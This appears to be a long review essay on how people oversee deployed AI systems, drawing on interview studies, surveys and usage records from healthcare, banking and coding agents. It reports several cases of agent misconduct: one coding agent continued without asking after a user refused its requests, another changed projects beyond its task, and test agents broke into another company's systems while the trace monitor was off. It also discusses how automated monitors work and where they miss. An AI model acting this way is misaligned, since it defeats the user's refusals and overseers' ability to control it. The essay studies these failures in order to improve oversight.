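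One participant said that start-ups were concentrating on insurance approval and billing because these tasks generally do not involve patient safety. They are less risky for patients than choosing a drug dose, but some risk remains. Pan's insurance team learns of some errors through approval delays, and a patient whose approval is late may start treatment late.

Many of the 20 participants were researchers, students or executives, and only two, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, are listed as clinical end users. The participants are well placed to say that a person signs off on almost everything, but they offer less evidence about how thoroughly that person checks the work, which was the weak point with AI scribes.

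### Testing without a benchmark

Alignment researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. Fifteen of the 20 teams in Pan's interviews had none. They relied on monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. Of the five teams with a benchmark, one built it from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from material such as logs and support tickets.

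The teams had practical reasons. One company that automates phone calls and other communication sets up different tools and local dialogue for each client, so a test written for one client would be of little use for the next. Teams also don't always have an older system to compare an agent with. Only 39% of the survey respondents who answered the question had compared their agents with existing software or with people doing the work. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) attributes such struggles to basic characteristics of language models rather than to poor practice. It is based on interviews with 19 practitioners, most of whom lacked dedicated evaluation infrastructure.

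Testing in use has a clear advantage for the sameness assumption, because a team that studies its own users' requests is testing the real product on the real task, which a developer's benchmark can only approximate. However, users then encounter errors before the team does. This may be acceptable when the users are employees who can recognise a bad answer, and 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served a company's own staff. Several interviewed teams had deployed internally first for this reason.

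Monitoring can also miss many errors. The insurance team checks low-confidence responses and a sample of the rest. Suppose the scoring model passes 900 of 1,000 responses, and 18 of those 900 (2%) are wrong. If experts check 5% of the passed responses, they will read 45 and find about one error on average. With a sample that small, even a doubling of the error rate would be hard to tell from chance.

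### Right once or right every time

Thirty-eight per cent of the 29 survey respondents who ranked their challenges put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Pan and colleagues define reliability as the chance that a system runs without failure for a given time in a given environment. A high benchmark score does not guarantee reliability, because a benchmark often tests a model only once on each question, while a deployed agent handles similar questions thousands of times.

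In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) compared how often a model was right on a single try with how often it was right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Their test has 544 questions, in families of four variants, that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team ran 18 models on the questions several times.

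| How the models were scored | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right at least once in several tries | 100% |
| Right consistently across repeats and variants | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

These models could solve the problems but did not always do so. Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). An engineer who tried an agent once on each kind of request would see results like those in the first row of the table, while the company's customers would experience something closer to the third row.

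Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it concentrates on weak spots and its scores don't measure how often a model fails at ordinary work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that an agent working only with text would do better. The test also excludes agents, because the team wanted to measure the model without the effects of tools and surrounding software.

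Still, people who work with agents have seen the same problem. One of Aránguiz Dias's participants described asking a group of cooperating agents which clinical trials a patient was eligible for. Sometimes the answer was four trials, and sometimes none. Knowing that the system is usually right would do little to reassure a doctor treating one patient. The sameness assumption usually concerns differences between the test and the product, but here it can fail even when the model, patient and question are identical.

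### Why a better model can break a working agent

An agent consists of a model and what engineers build around it, including its instructions, the code that reads its output, and the tests. Engineers adjust all of these to how one model behaves. For example, they might tell a model three times to check a date because it often skips this step. A newer model that follows instructions more literally might check the date three times and run out of steps. Or the new model might phrase its answers differently, so code that searches for a particular word no longer finds it.

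The instructions can be very long. Of 33 survey responses, 12% reported more than 10,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and Pan's interviews suggest that such prompts grow over time as teams add rules and exceptions. Each addition may fit the prompt more closely to the old model. Upgrades were also one reason teams avoided retraining models on their own data, since they would have to pay to retrain each new version. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied.

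One team, whose agent helps engineers throughout software development, kept older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its workflows. This is a sensible way to keep an agent's behavior consistent, but a team can keep using an old closed model only while the supplier offers it, and 17 of the 20 teams used closed models.

A developer's safety tests of a new model therefore give alignment researchers incomplete evidence about the agents that will use it. The new model may be safer in general but behave worse with instructions written for the previous model. To detect this, a company would have to repeat its own tests after each upgrade, as banks try to do with vendor models, but most of the interviewed teams had no benchmark to repeat.

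### The people who write safety benchmarks

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed published safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. The five also described their own safety evaluations, none of which used published benchmarks.

Interviewees in industry constantly changed their internal tests, which drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Their published benchmarks mostly stayed the same, and only one of the five regularly updated his. He considered a question valid only until he shared it, because AI companies would then collect it as training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset.

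Another had planned to maintain his benchmark, but he heard little back after putting it online and presenting it at a conference, and he lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. A third, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He held training sessions and ran several rounds of labelling to get enough agreement. Similarly, the radiologists at Urbanside would each have outlined the same tumour differently. One of the others did not see such disagreement as a defect, because people in different parts of the world have different ideas of what is safe.

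These accounts support the critics of the sameness assumption, which is unexpected because benchmark developers have a reason to defend their own products. But only five developers were interviewed, mostly recruited through the researchers' contacts, and they worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and well-being. Tests for deception or for help with weapons may have a different history. A serious drawback of internal tests is that companies rarely share them, whereas a hospital or bank can read a public benchmark and judge how well it fits.

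### Faults, attackers and agents with their own aims

Pan's interviewees mostly described ordinary failures. Teams lacked tests for some situations, agents made more mistakes on complex tasks, and old computer systems restricted what an agent could do. Teams put correct output ahead of security, although 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Many teams assumed that restrictions such as read-only access would keep their agents secure.

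Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 and compared the answers with 874 reported AI incidents. The developers' concerns were about data, the model's behaviour and misuse by people. They were highly aware of these problems, but often took inadequate precautions early on, when preparing a project and choosing a model. They also complained that policies and regulations gave them too little guidance.

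In the work Gao and colleagues studied, "AI safety" covers concrete problems such as leaked data, biased output and misuse. Developers therefore share alignment researchers' concern with hostile users, but they mention a system's own aims much less often. One healthcare participant worried that "rogue strategies" could occur but had not seen any. The study can't show that developers reject the idea of AI systems with dangerous aims, because the researchers deliberately limited it to failures that cause immediate technical harm and set aside existential risks. They also left out strictly safety-critical fields.

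The source-of-harm assumption is therefore too narrow for these deployments, where engineers spend most of their effort on ordinary unreliability. Yet several of their controls would also help against a misaligned agent. An agent without permission to change a database cannot delete it, whether by mistake or on purpose. Other controls depend more on the agent being aligned. Instructions in a prompt work only if the model follows them, and a read-only agent could still write a misleading report that leads an engineer to make a harmful change.

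Tests can fail to distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which a benchmark for web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. A company choosing between the two by score would have no reason to prefer the first.

### Have the limits loosened?

Pan's interviews took place when Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 were among the best models available. The leading models have improved greatly since then, so the step counts in particular may be out of date.

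The newer evidence is thin but suggests that companies still tightly limited what agents could do. *Agentic AI in Industry*, published in May 2026, reports the most autonomous use of AI that each of 12 companies had in production, on a scale up to Level 5. Seven companies were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and one at Level 3. At Level 2, agents did bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and people or automated tests checked the results before anyone relied on them. The companies and the scale differ from those in Pan's study, so comparing the two cannot show whether any company had relaxed its limits.

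Whether companies will loosen the limits as models improve depends on why the limits exist. If engineers stop an agent after ten steps because it makes too many mistakes, they should be able to let a more reliable model run for longer. In Pan's full survey, which includes prototypes and research projects, agents run for more steps than the deployed ones do, so builders are interested in longer runs. But a better model would not speed up an insurer's response or settle who is liable when a patient is harmed. One of Aránguiz Dias's participants argued that society has no framework for letting a system that is sometimes wrong act alone where the stakes are high. Pan and colleagues also think human checks could remain as a deliberate part of the design.

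A middle course is to give an agent more freedom one type of action at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent take a type of action without asking once people have approved about 95% of its proposals of that type unchanged. Irreversible actions and those that could do widespread damage would always need approval, much as Google DeepMind's plan suggests. The 95% figure comes from one practitioner's article, and nobody has measured whether it is the right threshold.

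The number of approvals matters as much as the percentage. An agent meets the threshold if 19 of its 20 proposals were approved unchanged, but its long-run rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. The approval rate will also rise if reviewers stop reading closely, and under this rule the company would then remove the review. Before doing so, it could test the reviewers with deliberately faulty proposals, as Allegheny County could test its staff with altered scores.

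## Coding agents: how software developers supervise them

Banks and public agencies run on software, and AI agents write a growing share of it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on GitHub (a site where developers store and share code) with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Some of the code that agents can write does regulated work, such as approving credit or screening for money laundering (Kang 2026, *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*). The Bank of Thailand requires human participation or oversight when AI is involved in approving credit, and Kang argues that the same concern extends to agents that write the approval code. Kang proposes that a person approve the agent's approach before it writes such code, and approve the result before release. Kang illustrates the proposal with a fictional bank, so it does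 not show what anyone does now.

Companies set many limits on agents in advance, but a developer still has to supervise them on each task. Developers are the most technically able overseers in these interview studies. They can read and run what the agent wrote, and usually undo its changes. If the attention and access assumptions hold for any overseers, they should hold for developers.

### What developers do before, during and after a task

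For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, because confidentiality agreements and competition made developers at other firms reluctant to take part. Most participants worked for companies where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, so the four kinds of oversight the paper describes partly reflect these questions.

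The first is setting limits. A developer can list things the agent must never delete, or keep a file of standing instructions about the project. One participant called this file "the most important asset" and revised it constantly. Others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had chosen the model.

The second is planning with the agent. Participants asked for a plan, questioned it, and split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. One had learned to do this after agents made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one elsewhere hours later. Knowing how much to spell out was hard. Another participant imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would write a program that always stops at T, while a good programmer would realise that the program also needs a setting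 for the length of the stop.

The third kind of supervision, watching the agent run, was rare. Most participants never set out to read the reasoning trace, and those who looked at it generally skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that participants could skip watching because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers who delegate longer tasks may have more reason to watch. Correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable, and one participant found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

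Participants talked most about the fourth kind, reviewing the finished work. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Review was slow because participants had not written the code themselves. One spent quite some time working out how to change something as small as a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had altered something else.

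### Four shortcuts

Participants coped with the volume of code by taking shortcuts, each of which misses a particular kind of error. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is reasonable, since a developer who carefully rereads everything loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

Some participants treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that they did not care what happened in between. A plan only describes what the agent intended before it started, so rereading it will not reveal whether the agent departed from it. Participants had reason to expect such departures, since one complained that agents sometimes "go on a tangent".

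Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to look at the code. However, a test checks only the cases that somebody thought of. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

A third shortcut was to skim the code. One participant looked at the name and inputs of each function and asked whether the program needed it. This can catch an unnecessary function but not a necessary one that calculates the wrong answer. Participants also relied on the agent's summaries and diagrams of its own work. These may leave out whatever the agent overlooked.

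The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer did not know well, where they were least able to check its work. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of tasks. If half of each agent's errors come from a misconception they share, both will be wrong on at least 5%.

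### Passing tests and hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 interviews and a follow-up experiment that can show how many errors these shortcuts let through, which interviews alone cannot. The interviewees were regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. Some had deliberately stopped checking unimportant work. Others realised only later that they had not been paying attention, including one whose AI system had cited a nonexistent article.

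In the experiment, 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers, completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the supplied tests caught in two, and had a defect that the tests missed in the other two. Participants fixed the missed defects in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

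One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the defect. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. The table shows how far participants got across all the hidden defects.

| What the participant did | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
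| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Almost everyone checked something, so the main problem was what they checked. In five cases they saw the evidence but misread it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

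Skill seemed to help, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. A recent failure may have helped too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people. The tasks were also short exercises with planted defects, and one participant admitted to making less effort because they seemed unimportant. Professionals working on their own code might check more carefully, or they might have less time.

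### Asking for permission

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, sometimes dozens of times a day. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they respond to these requests. They then surveyed 115 practitioners recruited more widely, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Participants volunteered, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

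About 48% of the 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. Some 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. But a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a deadline three hours away.

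In the survey, 42% also said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. However, 67% of the full sample said they checked traces, logs or other records of the agent's steps. That is more than the Microsoft interviews suggest, but the question grouped all these records together, so it doesn't measure how many people read the reasoning itself.

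Refusing a request does not always stop a coding agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was helping to find a bug. After a while the agent carried on without asking, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits. The robot in the off-switch game has only one action to propose, so switching it off ends the danger. A coding agent still has its goal after a user refuses one request, and agents commonly look for another way to reach it. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. This would not solve a different problem that one developer described. The developer gave an agent access to a workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed others, all within its permissions.

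### What the usage records show

Usage records avoid some of the weaknesses of self-reports. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures from the product and an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

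| Measure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Say they read permission requests carefully | 48% | Salerno's survey |
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% | Claude Code records |
| Plans that users reject | 39% | Claude Code records |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Claude Code records |
| Dangerous commands that testers refused | 13.6% | Experiment |

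The 97% approval rate is limited evidence of carelessness. If 1 request in 100 were dangerous, a careful user who refused only those would approve 99%. Users also rejected some plans, which shows that they object when they have something substantial to judge. This is consistent with the effort that the Microsoft interviewees put into planning.

The experiment's results are more worrying. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a professional would, but the stakes were no lower later in the session, so low stakes alone do not explain the fall. Approval fatigue, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, would produce this pattern. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, and it had a commercial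 interest in the change.

Experienced users seem to supervise differently from beginners. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic analysis, reports that new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that part of the rise may be people adjusting the settings to their taste, since Claude Code then asked for approval of every action by default. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, but the records don't include cases where users should have interrupted and didn't.

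### Can automated monitors read what people skip?

Developers have better access than any of the overseers in the earlier cases. They can see the code, the agent's actions and usually some version of its reasoning, although the product may not display the full trace. The interviews show that developers often don't use this access, and even an easily readable trace offers no protection unless a person or another system reads it.

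In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its trace-monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running.

Alignment researchers can reply that software should do this reading, because software does not get bored. Shah and colleagues' plan already relies on AI for much of the monitoring, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. Anthropic's experiment supports the reply. Its automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer.

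According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, routine actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, skip the check. For riskier actions, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reviews what was flagged. Anthropic gives the check the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot argue for approval. The check can therefore stop a harmful action even if the agent's reasoning is misleading. It is less likely to catch an action that looks harmless but serves a harmful purpose, which a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch.

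Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up a proposed change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. That presumably includes a bank's credit approval system, so people still have to do the hardest reviewing.

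Monitors that read traces may also miss more as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the traces of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, because researchers poorly understand the limits of many techniques and some of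 the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

Automated monitors still leave some work for people. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so a user who may not have been following the agent's work has to take over after it has repeatedly tried something risky. Somebody also has to make sure the monitor is switched on. Monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators working inside AI companies test whether monitors cover every internal use of agents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of how well people and software oversee its agents. After the OpenAI breach, one of the most useful figures any developer could publish would be the share of its agents' activity that no monitor covers.

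## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the six assumptions with what people said and did in the eight kinds of deployment. "Mixed" means an assumption held for some people or tasks and failed for others. In the last column, "contradicted" means practitioners mostly dealt with other dangers, such as false alarms and missing data. It does not mean that hostile users or an AI system's own aims are harmless.

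| Case | Attention | Judgement | Authority | Access | Sameness | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical alerts | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Radiology and radiotherapy | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Medical scribes | Mixed | Mixed | Confirmed | Not addressed | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Banks | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Contradicted | Contradicted |
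| Child welfare and public agencies | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Automated vehicles | Mixed | Mixed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Agents in production | Not addressed | Mixed | Confirmed | Mixed | Contradicted | Mixed |
| Coding agents | Contradicted | Mixed | Mixed | Confirmed | Not addressed | Mixed |

Only three of the 48 entries are "confirmed", but researchers may prefer to study places where oversight is difficult, so this count is not a success rate. The columns are more informative. Every case that addressed sameness contradicted it. The results for judgement were mixed throughout, because people judged well when they had information the system lacked or a clear standard to compare its output with, and less well otherwise.

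### Oversight takes working time

Duke paid for a nurse's time and banks employ validators, but many of the other overseers had to fit their checking around another job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this the typical arrangement and argues that researchers therefore need to study oversight in real workplaces over long periods.

Employers can easily overlook this problem. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers of AI agents largely measure success by task outcomes such as speed and accuracy, which leave out what the overseer needs. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst saved 28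 minutes more, but somebody else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

Salerno and colleagues found that 40.2% of the practitioners they surveyed let coding agents run with little active monitoring, which is unsurprising given this pressure. Telling them to be more careful would not give them more time to monitor the agents.

### Checking by proxy

Most overseers look for quick signs that usually accompany a correct result, such as a passing test, a sensible plan or a high confidence score, rather than redoing the system's work.

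Sometimes the proxy is the AI system's classification. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans it had left unclassified. They had good reason to trust the tag. The researchers estimated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the programme would still have detected 16.7% more cancers per woman screened than it did without AI.

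A proxy is less useful if it leaves out the fact that matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched off approval requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so even a user who read the whole request would not know what they were approving.

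### Limits set beforehand, and changes nobody announced

Much of the effective intervention took place before the system ran. Engineers gave agents read-only access, developers questioned an agent's plan, and banks decided which uses of a model to allow. The people who set these limits had time to think and consult colleagues, but they could cover only the dangers they foresaw. Such limits also do little to prevent some errors. For example, a hospital that restricts an AI scribe to certain clinics does not stop it from leaving out a drug dose.

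Limits also depend on the system staying roughly the same as when people set them, and deployers often could not tell whether it had. Vendor updates caused some changes, but a data fault caused the one in Allegheny County. Requiring vendors to announce updates would therefore solve only part of the problem, and deployers would still need to rerun their own test cases.

### Why the cases differ

The sharpest contrast in the table comes from how long a system can wait for a person to act. The authority assumption holds for many agents in production, which can wait overnight for approval, but fails for cars, which cannot wait at all. People do not always use the time they have, though. Developers could take as long as they liked over a permission request, yet theirs is the only case that contradicts the attention assumption outright.

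Feedback helps explain who learns to check well. Radiotherapy staff can see a badly drawn outline at once, and over time they learn which patients cause trouble. But a bank may wait a year to find out whether a borrower defaults, and a radiologist may never hear about a missed cancer. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, though practice may account for some of the improvement. Feedback can also be fast but misleading, as when a program passes its tests despite a hidden defect.

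An overseer's standing in the organisation affects what happens after they notice a problem. The Duke nurses generally deferred to doctors, whereas regulators expect bank validators to have enough influence to get a model changed. Standing also affects whether the system improves. Staff may stop sending comments if nothing changes as a result, as some did in Allegheny County.

A legal duty does not ensure that the person responsible can do the job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* examines breast screening in Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The researchers considered replacing one radiologist with AI but not both, partly because they understood the EU AI Act to require human oversight. But radiologists spend only 30 to 60 seconds on each examination, and the paper notes that somebody still has to define what "overseen" means. Doctors also disagree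 about who would be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Eight cases are too few to show which of these four variables matters most, especially as the cases also differ in many other ways.

### How 60 becomes 12

An invented example shows why a test can make oversight look much better than it is at work. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. A reviewer has time to read 20% of the outputs, chosen at random, and catches 60% of the errors in what they read. On average they will read 20 of the errors and catch

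100 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 12.

The other 88 get through. In a test that provided every output and enough time to read it, the reviewer would catch 60 of the 100.

| Change | Number that changes | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12 | 88 |
| Give the reviewer twice as long | Share read: 20% to 40% | 24 | 76 |
| Improve training or the display | Share caught when read: 60% to 80% | 16 | 84 |
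| Send riskier outputs to the reviewer | Errors among the 2,000 outputs read: 20 to 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Use a better model, or bar it from the tasks where half the errors occur | Total errors: 100 to 50 | 6 | 44 |

The test would misrepresent how much these remedies help. Better training would raise the test result from 60 to 80 but catch only 4 more errors at work. Doubling the reviewer's time would catch 12 more at work but leave the test result unchanged. The test also would not measure the gain from choosing well which outputs to review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, similarly argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not only on the reviewers' competence.

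Employers often add a second reviewer, and the two will find more errors if they read different outputs. If both read the same 2,000 outputs and make independent mistakes, they will find 84% of the 20 errors there, or about 17. If each reads a different 2,000, they will find 24 errors in total.

A better model prevents the most errors here, even if it makes the reviewer complacent. If the better model made 50 errors and the reviewer stopped reading altogether, all 50 would get through, still far fewer than 88. Complacency is a bigger danger where oversight works well. If a reviewer had been catching 90 of the 100 errors and stopped reading when the better model arrived, 50 would get through instead of 10.

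Reading so little is not necessarily negligent either. In Lijo's model of checking, a mistake takes κ minutes to find on average, R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and c minutes to deal with if nobody does. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate q is above

q† = κ / (c − R),

and the best time to spend on each output is then κ × ln(q/q†). Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error costs ten hours. This gives a threshold of about 0.85%. At the 1% error rate in the invented example, the reviewer should spend about 50 seconds on each output, which would catch about 15% of the errors. That is not far from 12%.

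The best checking time depends heavily on the stakes. If a missed error leads to a loss of 100 hours, it rises to about 12 minutes, and the reviewer catches about 92% of errors. The harm often falls on someone other than the employer, such as a patient or a family under investigation, and an employer that counts only its own losses will pay for too little checking.

### What a test that includes the overseer would need

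A test would have to reproduce the workload, error rate, incentives and delay to arrive at 12 and not 60. Workload largely determines how much the reviewer reads, the error rate affects how many mistakes they notice, and incentives affect both. Delay determines whether a warning comes in time. If 4 of the 12 warnings come too late, the reviewer prevents only 8 errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the time and mental effort that oversight takes, the quality of the intervention and how well people recover from the failure.

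*READY or Not*, a paper from the AI company Scale AI, scores an agent together with a rule for sending its work to people. Agents answered questions about 750 patient cases and stated how confident they were, and a reviewer was to check any answer below a chosen confidence level. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Agents with similar benchmark scores can therefore require substantially different amounts of human work.

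No reviewers took part, though. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of the referred cases right. If the true figure were 60%, Sonnet 5's combined accuracy would fall by about 9 percentage points (0.296 × 0.30). The method can also calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which an agent would still qualify, so a hospital could check whether its own reviewers reach that rate before relying on the result.

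#### Error rate

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, although they knew the proportion in advance. Taking a majority vote made this worse, because each person was slightly more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

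A field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform tested a remedy. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images participants had to label. The researchers added extra images with feedback and varied the share of these that showed cancerous cells. When that share was 50% rather than 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Participants were labelling cells, not checking AI output, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that a company could keep its reviewers alert by regularly giving them planted errors and telling them which ones they missed.

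Tests with frequent errors may therefore overstate how well people check in practice. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but reviewers who find mistakes in most notes have good reason to keep reading.

People can still fail to check AI suggestions carefully when errors are frequent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. By contrast, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that after a wrong first opinion, second readers had about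 twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. So researchers cannot assume that the rate of deference measured in one setting will hold in others.

#### Incentives

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why a rational person might accept advice from an AI system that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone expects to gain 0.80 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 pence by doing the work. Accepting the AI's answer is better if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time.

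To test whether bonuses could correct this, the researchers gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a bonus if they had worked out the answer themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3 pence bonus on every photograph, and the other could earn a 6 pence bonus only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

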